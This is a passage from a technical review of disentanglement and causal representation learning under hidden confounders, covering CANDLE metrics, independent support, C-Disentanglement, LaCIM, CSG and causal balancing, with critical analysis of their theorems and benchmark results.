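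Reddy, Godfrey and Balasubramanian (2021), in *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, found that a model can get a good IRS after very little training, even though its reconstructions are poor. The score also does not penalise a single coordinate for encoding two highly correlated factors. They propose two further measures:

- **Unconfoundedness (UC)** matches each factor with a chosen number of coordinates and measures the overlap between the sets. It is 1 if no two factors share a coordinate and 0 if they all have the same ones.
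- **Counterfactual generativeness (CG)** tests the decoder. Changing the coordinates for the background should change the background in the generated image, and changing the others should not.

They also built CANDLE, a set of 12,546 computer-generated images with six factors, including the object, its size and colour, and the background scene. The factors do not cause each other, but they are confounded. For example, very large objects do not appear indoors, and an artificial lamp interacts with each scene's natural light. On CANDLE, FactorVAE had an IRS of 0.88 but a UC of only 0.13, with five coordinates per factor. The best UC was 0.27, from a version of FactorVAE that used factor labels for 10% of the images and boxes marking the foreground objects.

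### Independent support

Image sets rarely come with labels for their factors, so a test of disentanglement that does not need labels would be useful. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, base one on the support of the coordinates, which is the set of values they can take. If U makes some combinations of factors rare but none impossible, the range of each factor does not depend on the others. A scatter plot of two such factors fills a rectangle, however strongly they are correlated. In the fruit example, colour and shape pass the test because some fruit are red but not round, even though these make up only 8.5% of the total.

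Mixing the factors usually destroys the rectangle. Wang and Jordan take one coordinate between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 2, and replace them with their sum and difference. If the sum is 4, both originals must be 2, so the difference is 0. If the sum is 1, the originals must be 1 and 0, so the difference is 1. The range of the difference therefore depends on the sum.

Their independence-of-support score (IOSS) rescales every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and measures the largest gap between the data and the full box, so a lower score is better. They tested it on four image sets, resampled so that the true factors had correlations above 0.8. For each set, they compared the true factors with versions mixed by a random polynomial and counted how often the true factors scored better. With IOSS, they did in 89% to almost 100% of cases. With total correlation, the kind of dependence that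 FactorVAE penalises, they did in 86% of cases on one set but in only 7% to 16% on the other three. Those three results are far worse than guessing because total correlation gives better scores to independent coordinates even when the true factors are correlated.

The test assumes that U rules out no combination of factor values. CANDLE violates this by design, since very large objects never appear indoors. The true factors, size and scene, would therefore fail the test, even though neither causes the other. The range of each coordinate must also be bounded. Two normally distributed factors can take any pair of values, and so can their sum and difference, so the test cannot distinguish the factors from their sum and difference. Wang and Jordan prove that, with these bounds and several technical conditions on how the candidate representations relate to each other, independent support identifies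 the factors up to reordering and (possibly nonlinear) rescaling of each coordinate.

Some newer methods avoid assumptions about how the factors are distributed and focus on how they affect the image. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that small changes in different factors move the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) replaces statistical independence with conditions on the process that generates the image. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that recombining parts of different images gives valid new ones. The model's score on a standard disentanglement metric fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when correlations were introduced into 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered scenes.

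### C-Disentanglement: independence within groups

In the fruit example, colour and shape are independent among apples and among pears. A learner that knew the type of each fruit could require independence within each type and allow correlation overall. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, turn this idea into a method. The user supplies a discrete label C for each training image, chosen from domain knowledge to stand in for U. The definition of disentanglement then uses the standard adjustment for a confounder. Leaving out the conditioning on the image, it requires that for every coordinate hᵢ, with h₋ᵢ for all the others,

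Σ_c P(hᵢ | h₋ᵢ, C = c) P(C = c) = P(hᵢ)

If C is the type of fruit and the coordinates are colour and shape, the left-hand side for "round" given "red" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This equals the overall share of round fruit, so the true factors satisfy the equation. Without adjustment for C, the probability that a red fruit is round is 0.81, so the true factors would not satisfy it.

The result depends on how much of U the label captures. Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

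- **C contains nothing about U.** The condition becomes ordinary statistical independence, which the true factors violate.
- **C contains part of U.** If type and place of origin both matter but C records only one of them, some correlation remains within the groups. The method may separate some factors and leave others mixed.
- **C contains all of U.** The sum equals the true effect of an intervention, and the correct factors satisfy the condition.

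In the third case, Liu and colleagues conclude that the factors can be identified. This does not follow from the adjustment formula, which shows only that the correct factors are independent within every group. Other coordinates might be too. For instance, if colour and shape were normally distributed with equal variances among apples and among pears, their sum and difference would also be independent within each group.

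### The cdVAE loss

The method's VAE version, cdVAE, gives each image one Gaussian distribution per value of C. For the fruit, the encoder produces one mean and set of variances on the assumption that the image shows an apple, and another on the assumption that it shows a pear. It also estimates a weight for each value of C. The decoder receives the weighted sum of one draw from each Gaussian. The loss has three parts:

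reconstruction error + error in predicting C + Σ_c KL( q(h | x, c) ‖ p(h | c) )

The second part trains the weights to match the recorded labels. New images therefore do not need a label, because the encoder estimates it.

The third part should produce independence within each group. To do this, it would have to pull the means for all apples towards a common centre, as the KL term in an ordinary VAE pulls all means towards zero. In the printed algorithm, however, the prior for each image has the same mean as the encoder's own Gaussian. The means cancel, and the penalty becomes

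½ (sum of variances − D − log of their product)

which is zero whenever every variance is 1, wherever the means are. Two coordinates could be perfectly correlated across all the apples without increasing it. Liu and colleagues also prove that their condition holds if each Gaussian has uncorrelated coordinates, but this applies to the encoder's random noise for a single image, and an ordinary VAE usually has the same property. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, any improvement probably came from predicting C and from having a separate code for each group.

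### Results on CANDLE and 3D Shapes

On CANDLE, cdVAE had a UC of 0.35 and a CG of 0.54. The best baseline, CAUSAL-REP, had 0.20 and 0.32. Wang and Jordan designed CAUSAL-REP to find features that are necessary and sufficient causes of a label. The partly supervised model of Reddy and colleagues, which was not among the baselines, came closer to cdVAE, with a UC of 0.27. The UC and CG scores for β-VAE and FactorVAE are identical to those that Reddy and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues may have copied them. If so, the methods may not have been compared on the same images, because Liu and colleagues say they resampled CANDLE to add correlations.

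Liu and colleagues used 3D Shapes to test how well models classify an object's shape in a new domain. In the training domain, a fixed fraction of the images, called the "shift severity", follow a rule that links colour to shape, such as "red objects are cubes". The rest combine the factors evenly. In the new domain, all the images combine them evenly, so colour no longer predicts shape.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

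| Severity | Domain | β-VAE | CAUSAL-REP | cdVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Training | 93.4 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| 0.4 | New | 80.7 | 82.1 | 84.5 |
| 0.5 | Training | 93.6 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | New | 80.7 | 81.9 | 84.4 |
| 0.6 | Training | 93.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.6 | New | 80.3 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

cdVAE was the most accurate in the new domain at every severity, by about 2.5 points. It still lost 10 points between domains, compared with about 12 for CAUSAL-REP and 13 for β-VAE. The loss hardly changed as the severity rose from 0.4 to 0.6, which is surprising if reliance on colour was its main cause. The comparison does not include an ordinary classifier trained by ERM, so it does not show how much any of these methods gained over standard training.

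At a severity of 0.5, Liu and colleagues also measured how well the coordinates recovered the true factors. The maximal information coefficient (MIC), which measures statistical dependence between two variables, was 31.9 for cdVAE and 26.8 for CAUSAL-REP. On interventional robustness, which measures how little the coordinates for a factor shift when other factors change, cdVAE only tied with FactorVAE, at 0.89.

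### Who chooses the label?

The choice of C mattered more than the choice of method. At a severity of 0.5, accuracy in the new domain was 79.2% with no label, slightly below β-VAE, 84.5% when C had two of the four relevant values, and 88.2% when it had all four. The experimenters could supply these labels because they had created the correlation. Someone with real photographs would have to guess the confounder and record it for every training image, so it would no longer be hidden in the training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on domain knowledge and that C must have a finite number of values.

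Some of the labels used as C are visible features of the image, not confounders. On CANDLE, C combined two object colours with two wall colours, and on a set of celebrity photographs, it recorded whether the person wore glasses. The adjustment formula assumes that C is not an effect of the factors, because grouping by an effect can create correlations. For example, if a shop stocks only fruit that are large or bright, every small fruit in the shop is bright, even if size and brightness are unrelated in the orchard.

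Grouping by colour may still improve a shape classifier, since colour cannot predict shape among objects that are all red. But the user must know in advance which feature is misleading. Independent support does not require this knowledge, though it did less well here. Training with the IOSS penalty gave 81.8% accuracy in the new domain, and adding the penalty to cdVAE gave 84.5%, almost the same as cdVAE alone.

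*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) extends the causal model of Suter and colleagues to a case in which one attribute has several unlabelled variants, or modes, which share hidden causes with the other attributes. For example, if the attribute were "apple", the modes could be varieties that tend to differ in size.

### LANCA: additive noise and spare coordinates

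Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, try to do without a label for the confounder. Their method, LANCA, assumes that each latent variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise:

Gᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Gᵢ) + Nᵢ

The encoder maps each image deterministically to a single code. A further layer learns a causal graph over the code's coordinates, predicts each coordinate from its direct causes and subtracts the prediction. Training penalises dependence among the remainders, which estimate the noise terms. The decoder has to reproduce the image from both the original code and the code that the learned equations generate.

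Ong and colleagues prove that the additive form forces each coordinate to be a straight-line function of its true factor, provided that the coordinate is a smooth, invertible function of that factor alone and the learned graph is correct. The proof covers only factors that have causes in the model. It also assumes that the coordinates do not mix factors, but preventing such mixing is the main difficulty in disentanglement.

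Ong and colleagues show that the method can fail when the encoder mixes the factors. Suppose G₁ causes G₂, with G₂ = f(G₁) + N₂. An encoder could learn h₁ = G₁ and h₂ = G₂ − f(G₁) = N₂. These coordinates are independent, so they satisfy the training objective with a graph that has no arrows. Ong and colleagues say that training tends to avoid such solutions in practice, but one of their main results is weak evidence for this. In simulated images of a pendulum, the pendulum's angle and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow, so the true graph has four arrows. The graphs that LANCA learned differed from it by 4.0 arrows on average, compared with 5.3 for an unsupervised version of CausalVAE, an earlier method with linear equations. However, a graph with no arrows would also differ from the true graph by 4.

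Because LANCA's noise terms are independent, it assumes causal sufficiency among the coordinates and has no separate variable for a hidden confounder. For CANDLE, Ong and colleagues gave the model twelve coordinates for six factors, hoping the spare ones would represent the confounders. This can work only to a limited extent. In the model of Suter and colleagues, the confounder U affects the image only through the factors, so a coordinate computed from the image can at most estimate U. If a photograph shows the type of fruit only through colour, shape and size, a spare coordinate for type has to be a function of those three.

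LANCA had a UC of 0.518 on CANDLE with five coordinates per factor, ahead of CausalVAE at 0.429 and FactorVAE at 0.270. Its IRS of 0.800 was also the best in the comparison. These figures are not comparable with the 0.35 for cdVAE. The set-ups must differ, because the UC for FactorVAE is twice what Reddy and colleagues reported. With one coordinate per factor, LANCA's UC was 0.560, meaning that 44% of the pairs of factors shared their best-matching coordinate. Choosing one of the twelve coordinates at random for each factor would give about 0.92. LANCA's CG was only 0.061, about the same as for β-VAE, so changing a factor's coordinate rarely had the intended effect on the image.

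Training on CANDLE also involved some supervision. All the models used the bounding boxes around foreground objects, and Ong and colleagues chose each model's settings by its UC, which requires the true factors to compute. They did not train a predictor in one domain and test it in another, so it is unknown whether LANCA's coordinates would help with a shift in U.

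## Separating the causes of the label from its context: the LaCIM model

To recognise a cat in a photograph, a classifier only has to separate the features that make the animal a cat from the rest of the image. It does not need a separate coordinate for every factor. In *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2021) propose the Latent Causal Invariance Model (LaCIM), which uses class labels and several training domains to separate the causal factor S from the context factor Z, even when a hidden confounder makes them vary together.

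### The causal graph

Suppose that several people photograph cats and dogs outdoors, on grass or snow. Let D be the photographer, U the time and weather, S the form of the animal and Z the setting. X is the photograph and Y the label, "cat" or "dog". The model has five equations:

U := f_U(D, N_U)

S := f_S(U, D, N_S)

Z := f_Z(U, D, N_Z)

X := f_X(S, Z, N_X)

Y := f_Y(S, N_Y)

The model includes the arrow D → U because one photographer may go out on sunny mornings and another on snowy evenings. The weather affects which animals are outdoors (U → S) and whether snow covers the ground (U → Z). Photographers may also choose different animals or settings in the same weather, so the model includes D → S and D → Z. These two arrows allow more than a latent shift, in which only P(U) changes.

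The animal and the setting both affect the photograph, but only the animal determines the label. The model has no arrow between the photograph, X, and the label, Y. Sun and colleagues have in mind cases where the image and the label are produced at the same time, as when a clinician records a diagnosis during an ultrasound scan.

The setting still predicts the label through the path Z ← U → S → Y. A classifier that learns this link may fail when a photographer with different habits takes the pictures.

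### What stays fixed between domains

D has no arrow into X or Y, so P(X | S, Z) and P(Y | S) are the same for every photographer. P(Y | X) is different, because it also depends on how often each combination of animal and setting occurs. With e marking whatever varies between domains,

Pᵉ(y | x) = ∫ P(y | s) Pᵉ(s | x) ds

Pᵉ(s | x) ∝ ∫ P(x | s, z) Pᵉ(s, z) dz

Suppose cats make up 80% of the animals on grass and 20% of those on snow in training, and the new domain reverses these shares. The setting is clear in the photographs, but the animals are so blurred that their outlines match the right species only 75% of the time. For a cat-like outline on grass, the odds of a cat are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1 in training, a probability of 0.92. In the new domain, the odds are ¼ × 3, or 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43.

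The best rule in training is to ignore the outline and call every animal on grass a cat and every animal on snow a dog. This is right 80% of the time in training but only 20% in the new domain. A rule that uses only the outline is right 75% of the time in both. The outline rule is not the best in either domain, since reversing the setting rule would be right 80% of the time in the new one, but a learner could not infer that reversal from the training data.

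With a sharp photograph the problem almost disappears. If the outline favoured "cat" by 1,000 to 1, the probability of a cat on grass would be above 99% in both domains. An earlier version of the work, *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (2020), contains a general bound for a one-dimensional S. The change in the mean of Y at a given x is at most

(steepest slope of E[Y | S]) × (steepest slope of the ratio between the two densities of S given x) × Var(S | x)

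If the image reveals S exactly, the variance is zero and P(Y | X) does not change. LaCIM should therefore help most when images do not reveal S exactly, or when there are too few training examples to learn P(Y | X) well for unusual combinations.

### The identifiability theorem

Fixed mechanisms are useful only if a learner can find them. The main theorem assumes additive noise, so that X = f(S, Z) + N_X and Y = g(S) + N_Y. It also assumes that, given U, each coordinate t of S or Z has a density from the exponential family:

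p(t | u, e) = exp( Σⱼ Γⱼ(u, e) Tⱼ(t) + B(t) − A(u, e) )

Normal and gamma distributions have this form. The functions Tⱼ are the same in every domain (t and t² for a normal variable), while the parameters Γⱼ can change.

Take two models of this kind that give the same P(X, Y) in every training domain, and write the second with tildes. Under the assumptions discussed below, the values that they assign to the same noise-free image satisfy

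T̃ˢ(s̃) = Mₛ Tˢ(s) + aₛ

T̃ᶻ(z̃) = M_z Tᶻ(z) + a_z

P̃(y | s̃) = P(y | s)

where the matrices M reorder the coordinates and the vectors a shift them. The two models may number or rescale the coordinates differently. But neither mixes Z into S, and they give the same prediction for the label.

The proof first removes the noise. This is possible if the noise's characteristic function, the Fourier transform of its density, is almost never zero, which is true of Gaussian noise. Noise that fails this condition could make two different models indistinguishable.

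Each noise-free image must then correspond to a single pair (s, z), so f has to be invertible. If a snowdrift hides the animal, a cat and a dog produce the same photograph, and no method can recover S from it.

The exponential family turns the rest of the problem into linear algebra. Suppose for the moment that U has only one value in each domain. Comparing the log densities of noise-free images in domain e and domain 1 gives

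log pᵉ(x) − log p¹(x) = [Γ(e) − Γ(1)] · T(s, z) + constant

because B and the distortion caused by f are the same in both domains and cancel. Every extra domain therefore adds one linear equation. If S and Z are single normal variables whose means shift, a second domain gives one weighted sum of s and z. A third domain gives another, and the two sums together contain all the information in s and z, unless the means moved in the same direction both times. With unrestricted densities, the difference could be any function of s and z, and the equations would not be linear.

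Sun and colleagues call the requirement for enough different directions a diversity condition. It requires the matrix of differences in Γ to have full column rank. They prove that, with enough domains, almost all parameter values satisfy the condition.

To isolate S from these sums, the proof applies the same subtraction to the label, whose distribution depends on S alone. This requires g to be invertible too, so that S can be recovered from Y once the noise is removed. The label "cat" doesn't determine S, because cats come in many forms. For categorical labels, Sun and colleagues prove only that identifiable models can approximate any sufficiently smooth LaCIM as closely as desired, which does not make the LaCIM itself identifiable. For example, if the noise distribution is known, enough data from Y = 0.001·S + N determine the distribution of S. The model Y = N is almost the same, but its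 label contains no information about S. All the tests on real images use categorical labels.

### Why the number of domains matters

If U varies within a domain, the data are a mixture. Let a be the distribution of photographs from sunny mornings and b the distribution from snowy evenings. If sunny mornings supply 80% of one domain and 30% of another, then

p¹ = 0.8a + 0.2b

p² = 0.3a + 0.7b

so a = 1.4p¹ − 0.4p² and b = 1.6p² − 0.6p¹. If the shares were the same in both domains, the two equations would be identical and would not separate a from b. A third kind of weather would require a third domain. In general, the number of domains m must be at least the number of values R that U can take, and the matrix of shares must have full column rank. A continuous confounder would defeat this step however many domains there were.

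The condition can hold but be of little practical use. With shares of 95% and 99%, the formula for the rarer component is b = 24.75p¹ − 23.75p², so small errors in estimating p¹ and p² become large errors in b.

In practice, the shares are also unknown. The proof obtains them from an older result about mixtures of exponential families, which requires the functions T to cover an open region of their space. The proof seems to have a gap. In the graph, D can change how S and Z respond to U, so a and b could differ between domains, but the proof in the 2020 version gives these components no domain index. It therefore directly covers only domains that differ in P(U).

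The theorem also requires m × R to be larger than the number of Γ parameters in either factor. With two domains, U can have at most two values, so m × R is at most 4 and each factor can have at most three parameters. The networks for Colored MNIST, one of the two-domain tests, used 32 coordinates for each factor, so the theorem does not explain the result of that test. Sun and colleagues name the number of domains as a possible drawback of the model. A single domain cannot meet the requirement, so single-domain methods have to break the correlation between S and Z in some other way.

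The theory behind LaCIM was tested on simulated data with two coordinates in each factor. The simulated confounder was normally distributed, which broke the theory's assumption that it is discrete, but having more domains still helped. The score was the average correlation between the true coordinates and the learned coordinates that matched them best. When the method ignored which domain each example came from, the two factors scored 0.41 and 0.71. With three domains they scored 0.63 and 0.84, and with five they scored 0.71 and 0.84, for the same total number of samples.

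### Training and prediction

LaCIM is a variational autoencoder (VAE) with an added label model. In domain e, it assumes

pᵉ(x, y, s, z) = p(x | s, z) p(y | s) pᵉ(s, z)

All domains share the image generator p(x | s, z) and the label model p(y | s). Each domain has its own prior pᵉ(s, z) and its own encoder qᵉ(s, z | x). For one labelled image, the loss is

−log qᵉ(y | x) − E[ w · log( p(x | s, z) pᵉ(s, z) / qᵉ(s, z | x) ) ]

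The expectation is over the encoder's distribution, and qᵉ(y | x) is the average of p(y | s) over that distribution. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second is the usual VAE objective, weighted by w = p(y | s) / qᵉ(y | x), which is larger for values of S consistent with the label. The training loss is the sum of the losses from all domains.

No part of the network represents U, so the domain's prior has to account for any correlation that U produces between S and Z. But the 2020 version describes a prior that starts from independent normal variables and transforms S and Z separately, which leaves them independent. If the experiments followed this description, the prior could represent changes between domains but not the correlation between S and Z within a domain.

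A new domain has no encoder of its own, so prediction relies on the shared parts:

1. Draw several candidate pairs (s, z) and keep the one that best explains the image, meaning the one with the highest p(x | s, z).
2. Improve that pair by gradient steps (50 in the experiments), with a term meant to keep the values from growing too large.
3. Discard z and choose the label with the highest p(y | s).

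The search ignores how common each combination was in training, so a cat on snow is not penalised for being rare. In the example with blurred photographs, this is like using the outline alone. The search depends on the generator having learned what a cat on snow looks like, which is harder if the training data contain very few such images.

### Results on animals and brain scans

The table gives percentage accuracy in new domains, averaged over ten runs, with the spread in brackets. The supervised VAE is the same model except that it predicts the label from both S and Z.

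| Method | NICO, 8 domains | NICO, 14 domains | ADNI, by age | ADNI, by tau | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.3 (2.8) | 59.3 (2.1) | 62.1 (3.2) | 64.3 (1.0) | 91.9 (0.9) |
| IRM | 61.4 (3.8) | 62.8 (4.6) | 62.2 (2.6) | 65.2 (1.1) | 92.9 (1.2) |
| Supervised VAE | 60.4 (2.1) | 64.3 (1.2) | 62.7 (2.5) | 66.6 (0.8) | 93.6 (0.9) |
| LaCIM | 63.2 (1.7) | 66.4 (2.2) | 63.8 (1.1) | 67.3 (0.9) | 96.6 (0.3) |

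LaCIM was the most accurate method in every column of the table, and it also beat three methods that the table leaves out. However, the supervised VAE, which does not separate S and Z, achieved much of the same gain over ERM. On NICO with 14 domains, the supervised VAE was 5.0 points ahead of ERM and LaCIM was 7.1 points ahead. Separating S and Z added between 0.7 points (ADNI by tau) and 3.0 points (Colored MNIST).

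NICO is a collection of animal photographs grouped by context, and the task is to distinguish cats from dogs on grass or snow. In the training domains, cats made up 40% to 90% of the animals on grass and 10% to 40% of those on snow. In the test domain, they made up 20% of the animals on grass and 80% of those on snow. Guessing would score 50%, so even 66.4% is modest.

Sun and colleagues suggest that LaCIM did better with 14 domains because the extra domains made the diversity condition easier to satisfy. Another possible explanation is that the link between animal and setting was weaker in the extra six domains, if the smaller test used the first eight in their list. In those six, the share of cats was on average 20 percentage points higher on grass than on snow, compared with 51 points in the first eight. The supervised VAE improved slightly more than LaCIM, though ERM did not improve at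 all.

A more direct test used 120 composite images, each showing an animal from one NICO photograph pasted into the setting of another. LaCIM classified 55% of them correctly, while IRM and four other methods scored 49% or 50%. LaCIM's lead over IRM is six images, and chance alone would produce a variation of about 4.5 percentage points. If LaCIM had relied only on the animal, its accuracy should have been close to the 63% to 66% on ordinary photographs, unless the pasting caused errors.

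ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, supplied 317 magnetic resonance scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. Sun and colleagues divided the scans into domains by the patient's age or by tau, a biomarker of the disease. In the split by age, the average age was 69 and 73 in the two training domains and 82 in the test domain. The test domain had only 63 scans, so LaCIM's lead of 1.7 percentage points over ERM amounts to about one more correct scan per run. Predicting mild impairment for everybody would have scored 56%. The graph requires age to affect the diagnosis only through brain features visible in the scan. If age affects the diagnosis in any other way, P(Y | S) changes with age.

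### Why ERM does well on this version of Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits. For Colored MNIST, Sun and colleagues labelled the digits 0–4 as class 0 and 5–9 as class 1, then coloured each digit red or green. The rule "green means class 0" was right for 95% of images in one training domain and 99% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. They describe S as the digit's shape, Z as its colour, and U as the time and weather when somebody painted it. In the trained model, changing a coordinate of S turned a 0 into a 7, and changing a coordinate of Z turned red into green.

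A classifier that used only colour would score 10% at test, whereas ERM scored 91.9%. The shape of a legible digit determines its class here, so P(Y | X) is almost the same in every domain, as the bound above implies. Learning shape also reduces ERM's training error, because colour alone would misclassify 1% to 5% of the training images. Arjovsky and colleagues say more generally that ERM is especially useful when some predictor has zero error in every domain, provided there are data from many domains.

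Their original version, the test with flipped labels on which IRM far outperformed ERM, removes this advantage. They chose the colours to match the flipped labels, so colour predicts the label better than shape does in training. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0% at test, so the shapes were learnable. IRM scored about six points lower, but its result depends on the choice of test domain. With the same colour agreement in training, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* reports worst-case errors of about 95% for ERM and 65% for IRM, both worse than guessing.

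Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse the effect of label noise for linear classifiers that are large enough to memorise their training data. Suppose colour agrees with the true class in a share γ of n images, and a share η of the labels are then flipped independently of colour. A classifier based on shape has to memorise the ηn flipped labels. One based on colour has to memorise more, by

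n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

With γ = 0.97, a colour classifier must memorise more exceptions than a shape classifier. The difference is 3% of the images without label noise, but only 1.5% when η = 0.25. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising examples requires larger weights, so noise reduces the disadvantage of relying on colour. In the original Colored MNIST, colour follows the flipped labels, so a colour classifier has fewer exceptions to memorise than a shape classifier. On real-data benchmarks, however, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that methods such as IRM outperform ERM, even after adding label noise.

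Sun and colleagues left the labels unflipped in their main test, arguing that flipping makes the digit a correlate of the label instead of its cause. Random flips alone would fit their graph, since the equation for Y includes noise. The greater problem is that colour in the original test depends on the flipped label, which adds an arrow from Y to Z. Colour then contains information about the label that shape does not, whereas LaCIM assumes that Z adds no information about Y once S is known.

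The 2020 paper does test the noisy version in an appendix, with a modified method. All domains shared the part of the encoder that infers S, and a penalty discouraged differences between the domains' average predictions. LaCIM's advantage over IRM almost disappeared. It scored 67.6% against IRM's 67.2% with two training domains, and 69.5% against 69.4% with four.

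## Breaking the correlation between latent factors: independent priors and balanced batches

LaCIM separates the causal factor S from the context factor Z by comparing several training domains. Other methods remove the correlation between S and Z directly, either by having the model learn the correlation and then drop it when predicting, or by choosing training images so that the correlation disappears.

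Suppose 200 training photographs show cows and camels on two kinds of ground:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 90 | 10 |
| Camels | 10 | 90 |

The hidden confounder U is the climate, which affects both which animals people keep and the ground the animals stand on. A classifier that uses only the ground is right 90% of the time in training.

### Weights that remove the link, and their cost

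Weighting each photograph by P(S)P(Z) / P(S, Z) makes animal and ground independent. A cow on grass gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and a cow on sand gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. A camel on sand also gets about 0.56, and a camel on grass gets 5. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 50, so the ground no longer predicts the animal.

The cost is that 20 unusual photographs now carry half the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

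(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 40,000 / 555.6 = 72

so averages over the weighted data are about as noisy as averages over 72 equally weighted photographs. If a share p of each species stands on its usual ground, the effective size is 200 × 4p(1 − p). It falls to 8 when p is 0.99 and to zero when p is 1. Discarding 80 photographs from each of the two large groups would also remove the link, but would leave only 40.

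### CSG: changing the prior

*Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proposes the causal semantic generative model (CSG), which needs only one training domain. CSG consists of a joint prior p(s, z), an image generator p(x | s, z) and a label model p(y | s). Its graph has arrows S → X, Z → X and S → Y, and an undirected link between S and Z. It has no variable for U, but the joint prior can represent any correlation that U produces. The central assumption is that only this prior changes between domains.

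Training uses essentially the same loss as LaCIM, for a single domain. There are then three ways to predict:

- **CSG** keeps the training prior.
- **CSG-ind** replaces p(s, z) with the independent prior p(s)p(z).
- **CSG-DA** learns a new prior from unlabelled images of the new domain and keeps the other two parts.

CSG-ind trains only one encoder, for the independent prior. Where the training loss uses an encoder for the original prior, CSG-ind multiplies the trained encoder's density by p(s, z) / (p(s)p(z)). This ratio is 1.8 for a cow on grass and 0.2 for a cow on sand, the reciprocals of the sampling weights above.

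Suppose the photographs are as blurred as those of the cats and dogs, with outlines that match the species 75% of the time. For a camel-like outline on grass, the odds of a camel are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 under the training prior, a probability of 0.25, and 3 to 1 under the independent prior, a probability of 0.75. CSG-ind, which uses the independent prior, is right 75% of the time in every domain. Predictions made with the training prior are right 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time where the link between animal and ground reverses.

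In that reversed domain, adaptation can do better than either. If a share q of the animals on grass are camels, then a share 0.25 + 0.5q of the outlines on grass look like camels. If 70% of the outlines on grass in the unlabelled photographs look like camels, q is 0.9. CSG-DA can then use the reversed link instead of ignoring it, and be right 90% of the time.

### What a single domain must contain

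Liu and colleagues prove that if a CSG exactly matches the training distribution of images and labels, its learned S is an invertible function of the true S, with none of Z mixed in. The learned Z may still contain information about S. As in LaCIM's theorem, the image must be an invertible function f(S, Z) plus suitable noise, and the label must depend on a one-to-one function g(S), which gives the class probabilities if the label is categorical. Instead of several domains, the theorem requires log p(s, z) and its first two derivatives to be bounded.

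This condition excludes a data set with desks only in workspaces and beds only in bedrooms, where nobody could tell whether the label refers to the furniture or the room. In the cow example, a model that mixed the ground into S would predict the labels of the 20 unusual photographs badly, so it could not match the training distribution. Strictly, the condition also excludes normal distributions, whose log density falls without limit.

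The requirement on g is as strict for categorical labels as it was for LaCIM. With two classes, a single number determines both class probabilities, so S can have only one coordinate.

As with LaCIM, the error bound for new domains depends on how noisy the images are. To leading order in the noise, the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction in the new domain is at most

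σ⁴ · B₁⁴ · B₂² · E‖∇ log( p̃(s, z) / p(s, z) )‖²

where σ² is the noise variance, B₁ and B₂ are the steepest slopes of f⁻¹ and g, and p̃ is the new domain's prior. Doubling the noise's standard deviation multiplies the bound by 16.

The last factor measures how much the prior has changed. Suppose S and Z are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8 in training. If the correlation becomes −0.8, this factor is 39.5 for the training prior but only 3.6 for the independent prior. If the correlation stays at 0.8, the factor is 0 for the training prior and still 3.6 for the independent one. The independent prior therefore makes the factor much smaller when the correlation reverses, but slightly larger when nothing changes. Liu and colleagues prove that CSG-DA's predictions are the best possible if the new prior exactly reproduces the distribution of the unlabelled images.

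### How CSG performed

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for ImageCLEF-DA and PACS are averages over four tasks each. MDD is one of five adaptation methods in the comparison.

| Method | Shifted-MNIST, centred | Shifted-MNIST, random | ImageCLEF-DA | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.9 | 47.8 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| CSG | 81.4 | 61.7 | 83.3 | 87.8 |
| CSG-ind | 82.6 | 62.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
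| MDD (uses unlabelled data) | 41.9 | 45.8 | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| CSG-DA (uses unlabelled data) | 97.6 | 72.0 | 84.3 | 88.2 |

ImageCLEF-DA has 12 classes of photographs from three collections. PACS has seven classes in four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). The experimenters pooled three styles for training and tested on the fourth. Switching to the independent prior added at most 1.2 points in any column. Separating S from Z seems to matter more, because a version with a single latent variable did worse in every test.

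The largest gains were on Shifted-MNIST, where the task is to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. In training, the 0s sit about five pixels to the left and the 1s about five to the right, with a standard deviation of one pixel. In the new domains, where the digits are centred or shifted at random, ERM did worse than guessing.

The theorem does not really explain CSG's success there. Fewer than one in a million training 0s would reach the centre, so position identifies the digit almost perfectly, just as the room identifies the desk. Something other than the overlap between S and Z must have led CSG towards the digit's shape.

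### Causal balancing

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, change the training batches instead of the prior. In their graph, the label causes the image, so Y takes the place of S:

X = f(Y, Z) + noise

The function f is the same in every domain, but the correlation between Y and Z varies. Every value of Z must be possible with every label, and the noise-free image must reveal both Y and Z. The method works as follows, with m labels:

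1. Train a variational autoencoder with a shared generator p(x | y, z). Each domain e has its own prior pᵉ(z | y) and its own encoder.
2. Infer z for each image and compute its balancing score, the list of probabilities pᵉ(y | z) for all m labels. Bayes' rule gives these from the prior and the label frequencies.
3. Draw a set of images at random from each domain.
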